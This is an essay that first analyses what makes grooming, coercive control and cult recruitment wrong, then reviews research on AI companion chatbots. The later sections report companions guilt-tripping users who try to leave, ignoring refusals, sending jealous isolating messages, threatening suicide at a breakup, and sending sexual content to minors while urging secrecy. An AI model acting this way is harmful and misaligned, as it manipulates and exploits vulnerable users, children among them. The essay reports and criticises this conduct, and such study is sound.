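A former cult member who can now judge the group freely may still find it hard to say what it did wrong. It changed her by small steps, hid where they led, cut her off from her family and made it hard for her to leave. It may also have approached her during a lonely year, profited from her work and left her worse off. Nearly all of this can also be true of a controlling partner. But good therapists, convents and ordinary marriages share several of these features, so listing them doesn't yet explain why these patterns are wrong.

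A feature is necessary if influence without it is never wrong in this way, sufficient if it makes influence wrong by itself, and aggravating if it only makes influence that is already wrong worse.

### Six practices that most people accept

The table describes a decent version of each practice, since all six can go badly.

| Practice | Small steps | Hidden end | Isolation | Cost of leaving | Works on a weakness | Who gains | Usual outcome |
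|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure therapy | Yes | No | No | Low | Yes, a fear | Patient; therapist earns a fee | Less fear |
| Schooling | Yes | No, but young pupils can't foresee it | Part of the day | Attendance is compulsory | Children depend on adults | Pupil and society | Mostly good |
| Monastic novitiate | Yes | No | Yes | Low at first, higher after vows | Not usually | Novice and community | Depends on one's beliefs |
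| Military basic training | Yes | No, but few recruits can picture war | Yes | High, since walking out may be an offence | Some recruits are young or poor | State; recruit earns pay | Skills, and danger |
| Mutual-help group for addiction | Yes | No | From drinking companions | Friends, fear of relapse | Yes, an addiction | Members help one another | Often good |
| Falling in love | Usually | Neither person knows it | Some | Heartbreak | Sometimes | Both | Varies |

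Nearly every feature of these patterns also appears in some accepted practice, so none of those features is enough on its own to make a practice wrong. The exception is a deliberately hidden purpose, which suggests that concealment is the feature that matters. But a table of accepted practices can only show which features aren't sufficient. To find out whether concealment is necessary, we have to look at wrongs that don't involve it.

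The novitiate, the trial period for a future monk or nun, looks most like membership of a high-demand group. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* openly calls religious life "a total self-giving". It also requires isolation, and canon 649 invalidates the novitiate of anyone who spends more than three months away from the house. But canon 653 lets novices leave freely, and canon 652 forbids giving them duties that don't directly serve their training, so a community that follows the rules can't keep them as a source of free labour.

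Catholic canon law requires religious vows to be free of force, fear and deceit (canons 656 to 658). A woman joining a religious order must be at least 21, and have lived under temporary vows for about three years, before she can make lifelong ones. The temporary stage can't last more than nine years. When her temporary vows run out she is free to go, but to leave before then she needs a grave cause and permission (canon 688). Leaving becomes harder in stages that she knows about in advance, and she decides again before each one. A superior can break these rules, or make a novice feel guilty for using them, but they still show how an institution can ask for a lifelong commitment and give people several real chances to refuse.

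### Testing each feature

Small steps can be kind, as in exposure therapy. Someone terrified of dogs might begin with a photograph, later watch a dog across a park and eventually stroke one. Starting with the dog would be crueller. Abuse also doesn't require small steps, since coercive control can begin quickly and intensely. The important feature seems to be how each step affects the person's ability to refuse the next. The patient can stop at the park as easily as at the photograph, whereas a child who has kept one secret for an abuser finds the next harder to refuse.

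Concealment can be harmless. Friends who lie to get someone to her surprise party hide where she is going, but she would probably welcome the lie, and it ends that evening. But hiding a fact that would have made someone refuse may be enough to wrong them. A group that denies its name to get a guest to come for a weekend has wronged her, if only slightly, even if she goes home on Sunday unharmed. Concealment isn't necessary for these patterns to be wrong, because a controlling partner may state his rules openly.

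Isolation alone doesn't make influence wrong, or basic training would be abuse. Its importance depends on what the person could have learned from others, whether those others could have helped, and who decided on the isolation. These factors can greatly change how we judge a school. Most pupils go home every afternoon to adults who can object to what the school is doing. Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. Supporters said this was for the children's good, but few people would defend it now.

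Schools may compel a seven-year-old in ways that would wrong an adult. In *Coercion* (2018), the philosopher Michael Garnett borrows Stephen Darwall's example of a child and an adult who both refuse to eat broccoli. Deciding for themselves is part of what is good for both of them, but only the adult has a right to decide. Adults can therefore sometimes overrule a child for her own good, which also means they can't use her agreement as an excuse for harming her.

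People depend on almost everything they value, including jobs, friends and children, and would lose something by leaving. The source of the loss matters. Anyone who leaves people they love will miss them. When a group orders a woman's relatives to shun her for leaving, it adds a penalty to the losses she would have had anyway, and this is usually a wrong in itself. But a recruiter can also wrong a guest who could leave without losing anything, so leaving doesn't have to be hard for these patterns to be wrong.

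A weakness can be a reason to help. People go to a therapist or a mutual-help group because of a fear or an addiction, and it would be absurd to forbid anyone to respond to it. Using the weakness against the person makes a wrong worse, because that is where she is least able to resist. The influencer's gain explains even less of why these patterns are wrong. A therapist's fee doesn't make the treatment exploitative, and a man may control his partner even when he loses a great deal by it. Gain is mostly useful as evidence, because an influencer who profits from someone's compliance has a reason to ignore her interests.

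A bad outcome is sometimes enough to make the pattern wrong. An adult who told a child truthfully everything he intended, and did not isolate or hurry her, would still wrong her terribly by abusing her. Deception, isolation and hurry matter because grooming also wrongs a child whom the adult never gets to abuse, for example when a parent finds the messages in time. By then he has already manipulated her trust and her loyalty to her parents in order to harm her.

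For adults, a bad outcome is neither sufficient nor necessary to make influence wrong. Soldiers die and marriages fail even when nobody was manipulated. A woman might be glad of a career she began because somebody lied to her, but that person still had no right to lie.

### Deception and harm

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions under the heading of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts accounts of what manipulation is into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

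It is easiest to explain why deception is wrong. A person can't weigh an outcome she doesn't know about, so whoever hides where the steps lead makes part of her decision for her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) goes further and defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This definition fits grooming, which depends on the child not seeing its purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't fit a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, because he wants his aim to be obvious. The same is true of a husband who sulks whenever his wife goes out.

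The deceiver can also mean well. In *Molko*, the case about the Unification Church, the two former members alleged that recruiters believed in "Heavenly Deception", which they described as the doctrine that it is acceptable to lie to someone to give him the chance to hear Reverend Moon's teachings. They didn't dispute that the recruiters were sincere. Such a recruiter may gain nothing and think he is saving a soul, but the Supreme Court of California still let the fraud claim proceed, by a vote of six to one according to the Los Angeles Times article *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*.

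The court objected to the use of a lie to "bring unsuspecting outsiders into its highly structured environment". A false name on a leaflet would have mattered much less if it had led only to a public lecture. Justice Anderson's partial dissent in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the same case under the other plaintiff's name, equated the "systematic manipulation of social influences" with religious persuasion. He had a point, since the phrase would also describe many revival meetings. But the majority didn't make the church liable for persuasion alone, because the plaintiffs' claim also depended on the lie.

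Harm is an obvious rival explanation, but hardly anyone thinks it is the full explanation, because it can be wrong to manipulate someone even for her own benefit. The strongest version appeals to the usual effects of manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that a manipulator replaces the choices of people who probably understand their own lives with those of an outsider who probably knows less, so even a kind manipulator will probably choose worse for them than they would.

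Deprogramming is a fair test of that argument. The *Molko* opinion discusses *Katz*, an earlier California case in which parents persuaded a judge to make them temporary legal guardians of their adult children, who were members of the Unification Church. The parents wanted deprogrammers to end their children's membership. They sought nothing for themselves, but they planned to take their children away from their friends and press them to change their beliefs. A higher court overturned the guardianship orders. If isolation and pressure are objectionable when a group uses them, they are also objectionable when worried parents do.

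A deprogrammed member may be grateful afterwards. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would forgive him, but it would have been better to help her honestly if he could. This suggests that the manipulation counted against his action even though she benefited, which the harm explanation cannot account for.

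### Exploitation and domination

Exploitation is a wrong that can occur without any lying. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett describes a Doting Wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own, while he also puts his own first, so neither of them looks after hers. Two spouses who dote on each other do nothing wrong, and neither does a parent devoted to a baby who can't reciprocate. The husband does wrong by accepting her devotion without trying to correct the imbalance. The leaders of a group do the same wrong when they have members sell flowers until midnight without considering what will become of them.

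But the sincere recruiter exploits nobody in this sense. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a broader idea, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator uses the other person's reasoning for his own ends. This idea fits Leydon-Hardy's claim that groomers want their target's participation, and it may explain why survivors find it so painful to have helped argue themselves into staying. Renzo applies his idea to kind manipulators too, because they impose on someone the end of achieving her own goals, when she should be free to choose whether to pursue them.

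Theories of domination concern what one person could do to another, whether or not he does it. Humphries (2018), in *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination*, uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a Roman owns two slaves. One resists him and suffers for it, while the other reads his moods well and gets time off. The second slave has an easier life but isn't any freer, because each favour lasts only as long as the owner's good mood. A woman who may visit her sister only as long as her partner allows it is in much the same position.

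Domination depends, though, on whether a person has effective recourse against unjust treatment. Being open to harm from someone is not enough, or every couple would dominate each other. Humphries imagines Alice, who must give up either a job she has long wanted or her relationship with Bryony. Losing Bryony would hurt, but nobody can have a relationship worth valuing without the risk of losing it. If Bryony treats her badly, Alice can say so and expect her to stop. If she doesn't stop, Alice can leave, which will be painful but won't ruin her. Humphries then imagines Bryony with an abusive new partner. If Bryony objects to the abuse, she may make it worse, and leaving may provoke something worse still.

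This account best explains why falling in love differs from coercive control. It also explains why a few calm months prove little, and why an abuser's kindness doesn't excuse him. It explains less well why it was wrong for a recruiter to lie to the guest, since she could always go home.

Another difficulty is that domination seems to describe the victim's situation better than the abuser's conduct. Humphries observes that Bryony would be much less vulnerable if she could leave without undue risk, which depends partly on things outside the relationship, such as whether she can afford somewhere to live. If a woman has her own flat and a protective family, a man who monitors and threatens her may never manage to dominate her, but he wrongs her by trying.

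Garnett's *Coercion* makes a related distinction between wronging someone and making her life go worse. He imagines a couple in which one partner is deeply in love and the other feels much less. The less attached partner, irritated by the other's religious practices, says the relationship will end unless the other cuts ties with their religious community. Nobody has a right to another person's continued affection, so the ultimatum violates no right. Garnett still thinks it is coercive in the sense that matters for how a life goes, because one person now lives under the other's will. The case involves isolation and dependency but no lies or series of small steps. It would look much worse if the less attached partner had encouraged the other's love to gain this power.

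### Is manipulation wrong in itself?

Sophie Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences how someone decides what to do, without giving her additional reasons, in a way that infringes some other right against interference. She rejects the usual assumption that something about manipulation itself makes it wrong.

She gives examples of manipulation that she thinks wrong nobody. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. A police negotiator plays on a hostage-taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender. Each example makes someone reason worse, so making people reason worse can't be what is wrong with manipulation.

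Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that manipulation is wrong by default, in the way that locking someone up is. We may lock up a hostage-taker without owing him an apology, but imprisonment still needs a justification. Parmer argues that either sales and sport are less innocent than Gibert supposes, or their conventions excuse tactics that would be wrong elsewhere. Parmer also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights in question. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is short, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that he will give up on Sue and date her instead. Gibert explains the wrong by Tom's right not to be misled, but Parmer thinks Gibert introduces this right only because her explanation needs it.

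Gibert's approach works well for coercive control. A woman has rights to her own bank card, her own phone and freedom from threats, and the wrong largely consists in infringing them. Child abuse and fraudulent recruitment are also easy to describe this way. Her view fits less easily with Leydon-Hardy's professor, who secretly offers a student money. He has probably infringed no right that a stranger would have against him. If he wrongs the student, it is because teachers owe students more than they owe strangers, and Gibert would have to add that to her list.

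Sean Aas instead proposes adding a broad right to mental integrity, according to an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026). He agrees with Gibert that making people reason worse isn't always wrong, but thinks some high-pressure selling is wrong even without deception, coercion or harm. He thinks such selling violates this right, which protects people from intrusions that neither their consent nor a morally authoritative convention permits. The right would separate the table's acceptable cases from its wrong ones fairly well, since the patient consents to exposure therapy and convention allows suitors to dress up and be charming.

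Much then depends on which conventions have moral authority. Wilcock's research suggested that the idea of men "taking an interest" leads women to accept early control as romance. If that convention could authorise a man's questions about where his partner has been, the right to mental integrity would protect women least where they most need it. Aas's word "authoritative" is supposed to rule this out, but it is still hard to judge which conventions are authoritative.

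### How the features work together

Shlomo Cohen thinks no feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls it a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. The resemblance is closer when someone exploits another person's vulnerabilities, isn't open or causes unwanted effects. He doesn't think manipulation is typically bad, and he thinks it includes the small non-rational influences people use to put each other at ease.

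A cluster view, on which several features together make these patterns wrong, explains why nobody has found one feature that makes all three wrong. But it would be a mistake to judge a practice by how many of the features it has. Basic training would have more of them than the open abuse of a child, and some features matter little unless others are present.

Suppose a recruit has ten friends outside a group, and each has a 20% chance of telling her something that reveals what membership involves. If the group hides this, she has an 89% chance of finding out from her friends (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 20% if she has only one friend left. Assume also that a recruit who doesn't know what is coming stays. One who does know has a 90% chance of leaving if leaving is easy, but a 30% chance if she would lose her home and friends.

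| What the group does | Chance that she knows | Chance that she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 100% | 90% |
| Isolates her | 100% | 90% |
| Hides the destination | 89% | 80% |
| Makes leaving costly | 100% | 30% |
| Hides the destination and isolates her | 20% | 18% |
| Does all three | 20% | 6% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, isolation alone doesn't change her chance of leaving, and concealment alone lowers it by 10 points. Together they lower it by 72 points, because her friends made the secret hard to keep. Large obstacles to leaving can keep her there without any secret, which fits the many controlled women who know exactly what their partners are like. Real friends also do more than pass on information. They can offer a spare room, so losing them makes leaving harder too.

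Small steps matter because they let the influencer put off the full demands until people are less able to refuse them. A group that announced its demands in the first week would be talking to people who still had friends and savings. If it waits until they have neither, it can tell the truth with less risk that they will leave. Late disclosure, as in *Molko*, therefore does little to show that a recruit agreed freely.

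Dependency also changes whom people turn to with their doubts. A woman who wonders whether her partner's jealousy is normal can ask him or a friend. If asking a friend means a night of accusations from him, she asks him instead. He may reassure her for a while, and the friend hears nothing that might cause concern.

The accepted practices break these connections in different places. The therapist tells the patient the goal, and the patient goes home to people who can comment on the treatment. The novice lives apart, but she knows what the vows demand and can leave. The soldier may not be able to leave, but the army's purpose is public, and courts and elected governments have at least some power over how it treats recruits. In abusive relationships and groups, the influencer has usually closed off most of the ways the person could have discovered a mistake or acted on it.

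### When the person knows and agrees

The hardest case for this explanation is a woman who joins Heaven's Gate already knowing what it will ask of her. The group hides little from her, and it is hard to say that anyone traps her, since many members did leave.

Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* helps to describe her position. It discusses what he calls practical deference, which means treating the fact that a particular person wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. This differs from trusting an expert. A patient who follows her doctor's advice relies on the doctor's judgement about her health. If she discovered that the doctor wanted her to take one drug but thought another was better for her, she would take the one the doctor thought better, while someone who deferred to the doctor's wishes would take the one the doctor wanted.

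Deferring to someone also differs from wanting the same things as they do. Garnett imagines a woman who has always planned a grand, conventional life and marries a man who wants his wife to live that way. She seems to obey him, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. To tell the two apart, an onlooker can ask what she would do if he changed his mind. Zablocki similarly suggests watching whether followers' beliefs always change just after their leader's.

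Garnett argues that a deferential person lives under someone else's rule even if nobody threatens her and she is proud to serve. But she may have chosen this freely. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists in wartime and then can't leave her post. The soldier has little control over her days, but she chose that life. Garnett calls such people "autonomously nonautonomous". Outsiders can think a deferential life lacks something valuable without claiming that the person never really chose it.

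This seems the right attitude to a contented nun, but it may not be right for the woman in Heaven's Gate. Garnett's deferential wife could at any time set her husband's wishes aside, weigh her other reasons and act on them, so her deference remains her choice. If Metz is right, some members of Heaven's Gate had lost much of this ability. Their original decision to join would then have to justify everything that followed, including things they could no longer assess.

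John Stuart Mill made a similar argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. We let people make their own choices because we value their freedom, and someone who sells himself gives that freedom up for good. The argument doesn't rule out every irreversible decision, such as having an operation, because the surgeon doesn't go on directing the patient's life afterwards. But a group that trains people not to reconsider keeps relying on their original consent after they can no longer take it back.

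The group's sincerity would not change this. In another abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy, Cara Addleman compares social groups with disproportionate power over how others form their preferences to a benevolent monarch, who dominates her subjects however well she rules. Addleman is writing about patriarchy, but the comparison also fits a leader who has taught his followers what to want, even if he never needs to threaten them and believes everything he says.

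## Which of these features have been found in AI companions?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika gives each user a companion of their own, while Character.AI offers millions of characters, many written by users. People also form relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried a companion and 13% used one every day.

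A chatbot can't hit someone, follow them or keep their bank card, but most other features of grooming, coercive control and cult recruitment could appear in a conversation. Researchers have looked for several of them. In the table, "documented" means testers have recorded a feature or users have described it, and "plausible" means there is reason to expect it but little direct evidence.

| Feature | Status | What people have observed |
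|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Documented | Constant praise, agreement and availability |
| Appeals not to leave | Documented | Five of the six apps in one audit |
| Ignored refusals | Documented | Sexual content that resumes after the user objects |
| Isolation | Documented in some chats | Jealous messages, but also encouragement to see friends |
| Secrecy | Documented | Users hide the relationship, mostly out of shame |
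| Dependency | Documented | Concentrated in a minority of users |
| Cost of leaving | Documented | Loss of the companion and its memories |
| Hidden aims | Plausible | Companies can earn more when people stay longer |
| Pressure from a group | Mostly absent | Friends are more likely to disapprove |
| Force, control of money or movement | Absent | None |

Most of this evidence comes from audits, interviews and online posts. It shows what chatbots write to people, but not how often, and none of these studies measured people's values before and after using a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the risks of companions as underexplored and likely to vary with the user and the software's design.

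### Warmth on demand

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had dated a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. The researchers found them through online forums and by writing to people who had posted about their relationships. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she began asking for its judgement more often. Another knew that if she complained about a boyfriend, her companion would take her side. At the Unification Church camp Galanti described, members praised guests for moving in the direction the group wanted, whereas these chatbots mostly praised users for what they already thought. That kind of praise is less likely to move users toward a particular set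 of views, but it still gives them approval they could lose.

Some chatbots made the first romantic move. Claude ended an essay for one user by thanking its "human partner", she asked what it meant, and by the end of the exchange they were a couple. But *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which covers the same 16 people, also describes users who pressed for the romance themselves. An 18-year-old declared her love to DeepSeek, a general assistant, for three or four days while it told her she should love someone in the real world. It agreed to the relationship after she said its refusals were hurting her. A 19-year-old man told Grok what kind of intimate conversation they were about to have. If the last two had been conversations between people, we would worry more about the user's conduct than the companion's.

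Other people may drift into a relationship they weren't looking for. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend or a partner. We would expect this if people were drawn in by small steps, since many cult recruits also join for one reason and stay for another. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether users came to see the chatbot this way later, and some may have answered "entertainment" because it was less embarrassing than "companionship".

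### Saying goodbye

The most systematic evidence is about how companions respond when users try to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies.

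They judged the reply manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose). The paper's abstract gives a rate of 37% across 1,200 "real farewells", but that is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. A program wrote the farewells, not real users.

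About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Others claimed that the user's departure would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back. Counting only these stronger kinds, the rate of manipulative replies for the five apps is about a quarter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some possessive replies may have come from characters designed to be possessive. But these replies came after only four exchanges, in which the user gave no sign of wanting drama.

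To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then choose a goodbye message. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
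|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Suggests it is too early to go | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Mentions "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and the differences are too large to be chance. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but people who got the neutral reply sent only about a quarter of a message on average. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds, and people presumably spent part of that finding out what the "one more thing" was.

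Few people seem to have changed their minds about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% the participant said again that they wanted to go. In 43% the participant answered politely, sometimes reassuring the companion. Some people apparently find it awkward to leave a chatbot, much as Milgram's volunteers found it hard to defy an experimenter to his face.

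The questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or annoyance. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. But these participants had talked to the companion for only 15 minutes, so guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to one every night for a year.

In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. A groomer needs time to build trust, but this tactic seems to need hardly any time. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange with a fictional app. They rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to stop using the app. Replies that pleaded or described restraint put people off much more. So the "one more thing" reply, the most effective tactic, was also one of the least likely to drive customers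 away.

The tactic can only work on people who say goodbye, and many users just close the app. In three sets of earlier conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, although the share rose as conversations got longer.

### When a user says stop

Some companions behave much more like a controlling partner. A 21-year-old woman in the interview study dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a possessive man in a novel she hadn't read. It insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she told it to stop turning a dinner scene sexual, it apologised and then did it again. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. She left anyway, but the threat made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

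Teenagers describe similar problems in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The researchers searched 895,600 Reddit posts for language about attachment and overuse, and used a language model to pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they paraphrase to protect the writers. One user set up a chatbot character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue.

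The researchers searched for signs of trouble, so the number of complaints can't show how common such behaviour is. They also couldn't check anyone's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the time when it attributed a post to a teenager, by the researchers' standard, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

One user dealt with a chatbot's unwanted advances by rewriting its messages. Nobody can do that to a controlling partner, and being able to do so makes an ignored refusal much less dangerous. But Namvarpour and his co-authors worry that teenagers whose first romantic conversations are with a chatbot that keeps trying to get around a refusal may come to expect the same from people. This is plausible, though the posts don't show that it has happened.

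### Sexual conversations with minors

In another of these posts, a user told a chatbot that they were underage, and the sexual content continued. In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults spend 50 hours talking to Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. The groups logged 669 harmful exchanges and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Some characters told the supposed child to hide the relationship from parents.

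The testers were looking for harmful content and may have steered conversations towards it, so these figures don't show what an ordinary child would encounter in an hour, but they show that safeguards on children's accounts failed many times. In England, an adult who sent a child such messages could be prosecuted even if they never planned to meet the child.

Companies have sometimes allowed this behaviour on purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers mostly hypotheses about what companions might do to people, but it also cites a news report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it removed the passage after reporters asked about it. The rules are better evidence about the company than bad chats are, because they record what it had decided to accept.

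The best-known court case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the allegations of a mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She says he became deeply attached to a Character.AI character, withdrew from his other activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. These are one side's claims, and even if they are all true, it would be hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

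In late 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies further rules when companion operators know a user is a minor. Operators must tell the minor that the companion is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against some kinds of sexual content.

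The reminders may achieve less than lawmakers hope, because most users already know they are talking to a machine. Namvarpour and colleagues found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. One man in the interview study said it felt really bad when his companion sometimes reminded him that it was an AI, but he did not say that this made him want to stop.

Some teenagers' posts support limits on sexual content but object to losing access altogether. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform when it asked for a face scan, because they feared hackers or losing their anonymity. A ban protects children from sexual content, but it can also suddenly take away something they rely on, so it matters how a company withdraws the service and what it offers instead.

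### Isolation and secrecy

The clearest attempt at isolation in the interviews involved a 21-year-old woman who had both a companion and a human boyfriend. While she was visiting her boyfriend, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming it could be better. She had already started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" in the chats because the companion reacted less badly to that. Women with jealous partners do similar things to avoid a scene. But she could placate the companion by typing a different word, and she still made the visit.

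Chen and Hiniker also report companions claiming that family or friends wouldn't understand the user. In their fairly mild example, a woman's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, and her companion wrote that they might not understand how much it meant to her. It promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand. A good friend might say that once, but it would be much more troubling if the companion said it every week. The researchers saw only the excerpts that users chose to share, so they couldn't tell how often it did.

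Some companions also encourage people to seek out other people. A shy student who dated a Replika companion says its pep talks helped her make friends at college, although it also told her she would always have it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a chatbot urged a user to see a therapist, which upset her because she couldn't afford one.

That study analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that consisted only of storytelling. The researchers coded what users wrote. Only five histories contained claims that the companion was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, and five contained statements that the user didn't need to talk to anyone else. This suggests that few users reject other people outright, at least when writing to the chatbot.

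A companion could still crowd out friends without criticising them, by taking up the user's evenings. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which this happened for some groups. De Freitas considers the question open, because the strongest studies he reviews, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, had no comparison group that went without AI.

Most of the secrecy in the interviews came from shame. A 24-year-old man said the worst part of the relationship was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would think he was crazy. Another man lied to his artist friends, who strongly oppose AI. Nobody had asked these men to keep a secret, so it would be unfair to compare their companions with an abuser who demands silence. But the secrecy may similarly leave them without an outside opinion. In Leydon-Hardy's example, a student who keeps the conference money secret has only the professor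 to help her interpret it. Someone too ashamed to mention a chatbot to friends may end up asking the chatbot whether the relationship is healthy.

Other users put hardly any pressure on the people in these studies. Videos on TikTok and YouTube led some of them to try a companion, but they heard mostly criticism from friends and online commenters. Online communities can also help people to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described compulsive chatbot use and how they had tried to quit.

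### Dependency and the cost of leaving

Nguyen and his co-authors found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63% of the 114 histories and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The 63% includes mild behavior, such as sharing details of one's private life. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which includes asking it about its life as a spy. Emotional dependence, the researchers' term for a stronger reliance on the chatbot for comfort, appeared in 16 histories, or 14%. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages with any sign of overreliance.

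The study also used "harm" broadly. In one of the 12 cases, a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied with a question about his name. He was understandably heartbroken and furious, but the companion had ignored him rather than controlled him. The study could also have missed the worst cases, because people who depend heavily on a companion may be the least willing to share their chats. The researchers rightly treat these signs as reasons for a closer look, especially when several recur together.

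Leaving a companion is physically easy. One woman who had turned to hers after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. A student lost interest after his exams. But of the 16 people interviewed, seven broke up with their companion and five of those went back. A 20-year-old woman who couldn't stay away for more than a few days said it felt like taking drugs. Shen and colleagues think "addiction" is the right word for some users, but acknowledge that critics see too little evidence of serious consequences to justify the term.

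Companies can make leaving feel worse. Shen and her co-authors quote a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose their chats and "the love that we shared". People need to know that they will lose their chats, but the mention of love doesn't help them decide. The message came from the company's own account page, so it can't be explained as a character playing a role.

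Users who leave an AI companion mainly lose the companion itself. In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet. Companies can also cause this loss for users who want to stay. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts became sadder and many wanted the old companion back. Several of the 16 people interviewed had a similar experience when an update changed their companion or wiped its memory. People who shun a member of a high-demand group could choose to stay in touch, but whether these users kept their companions depended entirely on a company's decisions.

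Some people stay because they feel responsible for the companion. One teenager in the Reddit study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. Knox and co-authors quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer log in. De Freitas suggests that simulated distress gives people a second reason to stay, since leaving would mean abandoning someone who seems to need them as well as losing comfort. His experiment gives this idea little support so far, because pleading was among the least effective ways to keep users, and guilt explained none of the effect. But he predicts that such appeals work better on people who are already attached, and the experiment didn't include any.

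No companion controls anyone's money the way a partner with her bank card does, but some apps can make users pay to resolve a quarrel. One woman's companion would get angry and block her. She soon used up her free daily messages winning it back, and then had to pay. Her position was still very different from that of a woman whose partner controls her home and income, because she could stop at any time without losing either.

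### Whose aim, and is it hidden?

Most users know that the company wants to make money. They are less likely to know whether a particular jealous message or sudden argument serves that purpose. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users, but they interviewed users, not designers. De Freitas and co-authors also infer the motive from the business model.

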